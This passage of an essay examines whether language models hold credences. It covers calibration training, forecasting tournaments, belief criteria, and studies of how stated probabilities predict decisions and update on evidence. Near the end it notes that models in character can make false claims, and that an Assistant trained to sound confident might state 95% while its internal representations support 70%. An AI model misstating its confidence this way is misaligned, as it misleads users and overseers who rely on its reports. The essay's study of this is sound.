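| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would have an error of 0.37 if it stated 100% every time. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the error was still 0.21, which is large but less than half that of the model trained only for correctness.

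Damani and colleagues also averaged the token probabilities within each answer of the model trained only for correctness. On HotpotQA, these averages separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the Brier-trained model's stated probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69, but their calibration error was 0.36. On the other datasets, the stated probabilities did better on both measures. A second network trained to judge the answers had calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, so a separate network can provide much of the benefit without asking the answering model for a probability.

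This training doesn't show that the model had accurate credences beforehand. Researchers can pay people according to the Brier score, giving them a reason to reveal a belief they already hold. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model can't receive money and may not want it. Reward training instead changes the network until it writes probabilities that score well. Those probabilities could reflect knowledge the model already had or a new skill of recognizing difficult questions.

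### How well stated probabilities track events

Early studies of models without such training had mixed results. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, and a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated. In a newer comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the post-trained models' stated percentages were much worse calibrated than their token probabilities.

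Dixon also found that probabilities calculated from phrases did better than the confidence the models stated, in a test of two models that assessed economic and financial text. But Dixon's method groups the phrases by meaning and then fits a correction on cases with known answers, so the result doesn't show that raw token probabilities would do better. Dixon also warns against treating uncertainty about words as uncertainty about the world.

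Forecasting tournaments are a harder test, because the training text was written before the outcomes were known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters. Metaculus's own systems all use the same prompt, which gives the model a persona ("You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job"), includes recent news and specifies a final line of the form "Probability: ZZ%".

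In spring 2026, a team of the ten best AI systems competed with ten professionals on 99 questions. The AI team's head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, where a forecast is a single percentage, its score was −2.51. The overall score had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an overall score of −0.26 for summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

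The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had clearly beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A system could therefore do well on those questions by copying the price. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, so the systems could not copy them directly.

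The tournaments are good evidence that stated probabilities can track real events about as well as expert forecasts do. But they test whole systems, many of which search for news and combine several runs or models. An assistant that states a probability in a single reply may do much worse.

### Whether hedged wording should match answer frequency

Models express doubt in words more often than in percentages. Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 that this wording should match the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by how likely the model was to generate its answer. If a model gave the same answer almost every time but sounded unsure, they counted that as unnecessary hedging. Wagner and Abend object that in their birthday example the model should give the same date every time, and only the wording should show how likely that date is to be right.

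If such dates are right 60% of the time, a model that always adds "I'm not sure" falls short of Yona and colleagues' standard, even though the hedge is accurate and helps the user. Wagner and Abend are right about this case, at least for models whose training has concentrated their answers.

If the model names ten different birthdays for one person in 100 samples and sounds certain each time, at least nine of the ten dates must be wrong, so the confident wording is misleading. On Wagner and Abend's own account, a model that aims at accuracy shouldn't vary its answer like this unless the options are equally good. Low answer frequency with confident wording is therefore evidence of a fault on either view, but high frequency with hedged wording isn't.

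Words also have to mean the same thing to the model and the reader. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers and compared the numbers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but rated "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%. A percentage would avoid this misunderstanding, although it could still be wrong.

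### Whether any of these numbers is a credence

Even an accurate probability might not be a belief, since a table of past rainfall gives useful probabilities but has no beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defends three claims about researchers who say that a model is "70% confident".

They argue that researchers generally mean this literally. It can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers apply it to claims about films and chemistry, not only to claims about the next token. It also can't just mean that a method produces useful figures, since many researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

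Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Credences could explain how a model finds its way around a simulated room, but so could statistical patterns in text. Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. This shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the network stores a credence for each proposition.

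Their last claim is that the usual measurements might be unreliable even if models do have credences. Token probabilities belong to words, while credences belong to propositions, so researchers need a rule for converting one into the other. Suppose someone asks whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a model gives these probabilities to its reply:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
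| "Absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| "Triangle" | 0.05 |

The credence is 50% if only "Yes" counts and 60% if "Absolutely" counts too. Considering only the replies that clearly agree or disagree gives 0.60/0.80, or 75%. But "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its meaning with its probability of 0.15. Rewording the question could change all these figures.

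Answer frequency is a problematic measure of credence because users can change it by adjusting the sampling settings. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, but they say that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should reveal a credence. A theory that Nakkiran and colleagues published a year later partly explains this for base models, though it doesn't show that the network holds a belief.

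Keeling and Street argue that a single report can't directly reveal a credence, because stated probabilities vary from one sample to the next. The variation matters little if the reports are close together. When the true chance is 70%, a model that states 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an average Brier penalty of 0.22, compared with 0.21 if it always stated 70%. A more serious problem is that the reports could all be the same because the model has learned to write a standard figure.

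### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what a representation inside a network would have to be like before it made sense to call it a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and it shouldn't change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
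- Uniformity: the same method should be able to read it for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as one would on a belief, when deciding what to write.

No single criterion is enough to identify a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein studied probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had relied on a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a criterion, because "most Westerners believe this" could follow much the same logical patterns as "this is true".

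The criteria are meant for internal representations, but applying them to the three measurements shows what each one lacks:

| Criterion | Token probability | Answer frequency | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Often good in base models, overconfident after reward training | Often good in base models, overconfident after reward training | Good in the best forecasting systems, poor in many smaller models |
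| Coherence | Adds up to 100% over tokens, but can change with the wording of the question | Adds up to 100% over answers, but can change with the wording of the question | Nothing makes related figures agree |
| Uniformity | Depends on the vocabulary and answer format | Needs a way to group answers for each subject | The same question works for any subject |
| Use | Selects the next token, not what the model treats as true | One reply can't rely on the results of other samples | Can guide later text once the model has written it |

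Token probabilities always add up to 100%, but this is a weak form of coherence because it doesn't make the answers to different questions consistent. For example, a model could give "Yes" a probability of 80% when asked whether it will rain and 40% when asked whether it will stay dry. These add up to 120%, even though only one of the two can happen.

The criterion of use is the hardest to meet. An answer frequency describes many separate runs, so it can't influence any one of them. A stated probability can influence later text, but only after the model has written it. So at best, all three are measurements of a belief, not the belief itself. To show that a model uses a belief, researchers can alter the activations that seem to represent truth and check whether its answers get worse, as Marks and Tegmark did in 2023. They can also test whether a stated probability predicts what the model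 does when it hasn't just written that probability.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) took the second approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

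They asked 16 separate questions about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision. Most of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. For example, a model might have to decide whether to act if the probability must exceed one-third, whether to accept a bet that wins two points or loses one, and whether to act when missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/3.

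Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all the answers to a case. For each yes-or-no question j, their formula is

log[p(yes) / p(no)] = αj + βj × log[z / (1 − z)]

where βj is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β on some cases, then estimated z for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the others.

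The most capable models were highly predictable. Given two cases, the formula usually ranked the models' answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. It remained accurate for types of question and areas that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder found that, in the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the above-chance predictive value of all the other answers combined. For example, suppose chance gives a score of 0.50. If all the other answers together predicted a decision with a score of 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.86, its share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

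Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher z to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent question about a threshold. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

These results support the case for stated probabilities, because the model made the decisions in separate requests, where it had not just written the figure. Part of the advantage over other answers comes from the format, since a percentage can carry more detail than a "yes" or "no". The results don't show that z is correct, or that any part of the network stores it. A model that only judged how alarming a patient's record looks could answer all 16 questions consistently.

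### Equal estimates that change differently

A belief should also change sensibly when new evidence arrives, and a stated probability doesn't show how much it would change. Two people might start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. If one then sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, both will give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first person's estimate rises to 60% and the second's only to 51%.

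Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence it is worth its weight. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin in different forms. Some prompts listed every toss, and others only stated the counts. The researchers then added the same new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. They calculated the weight as

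w = m × a / S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is the influence of the old share of heads on the final estimate, and S is the influence of the new share. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

A list of 64 coin tosses and a summary of its counts contain the same evidence about the coin, so a model should weight each as 64 tosses. The models weighted the list as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

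If half of the 64 old tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, the ideal estimate is 55%. A model that updated in the same way but gave the old tosses the weight of nine would reach 65%, and one that gave them the weight of 151 would reach 52%.

The form of the evidence also affected the measurements differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads on the next toss followed a list of 64 tosses fairly closely, moving 0.74 percentage points for each one-point change in the share of heads. It hardly responded when the prompt stated the coin's rate of heads. In the three smallest models, including Llama, the estimate given in answer to a question responded much more to stated information than to a list. A prompt could therefore change such a model's stated estimate without changing how it continues a series of tosses.

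The researchers also changed estimates directly by altering the models' activations. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this could produce the same estimate as a list of tosses, but 16 new tosses undid the change. An unrelated passage of similar length did not undo it, so the longer text alone does not explain the reversal.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it and recompute its weight from the context each time. When a reasoning step first wrote down the counts, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. They then relied on the written count even when it was wrong.

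This result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A stated probability can predict a model's decisions well while the evidence stays the same, without showing how the model would respond to more evidence. This is partly unavoidable, because one number can't express both content and weight. But the difference between the results for a list and for its summary is a failure of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief has to change coherently over time, though they are more willing to require this within one conversation than across training. The requirement is hard to avoid for an assistant that reads new evidence as it works.

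### The model or the Assistant

If a model has a belief, it isn't clear whether the belief belongs to the network, to the Assistant or to one particular conversation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask mainly whether the network represents the world, and mainly whether the chatbot built on it has tendencies to act. They find strong evidence that networks represent the world, but inconclusive evidence for the stable tendencies to act that beliefs and desires also require.

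Smolin and Wilder measured how much a belief depends on the conversation. They had two models reason about each of 30 cases per area five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning, and the rest appeared even when the reasoning was identical.

Answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict answers given after a different piece of reasoning about the same case, as we'd expect if both drew on the same network's knowledge. Predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. The facts of the case alone can't explain this improvement, because the case didn't change. This suggests that the hidden number partly measures a view the model reached in that conversation.

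The difference between the network and the character is clearer in role-play. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, models could make false claims in character while their internal representation of the facts hardly changed. A percentage stated in character may therefore be the character's opinion. The same could be true of the Assistant, which is also a character. A model trained to sound confident might state 95% while its activations carry information that would support 70%.

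Smolin and Wilder's method could test whether the beliefs belong to the network or to the characters it plays. Researchers could ask the Assistant and a reckless character for probabilities and decisions about the same patients. If one hidden number per patient explained both characters' decisions, and only their thresholds for acting differed, the belief would seem to belong to the network. If the characters ranked the patients differently, and each character's stated probabilities predicted only its own decisions, it would make more sense to attribute the beliefs to the characters.
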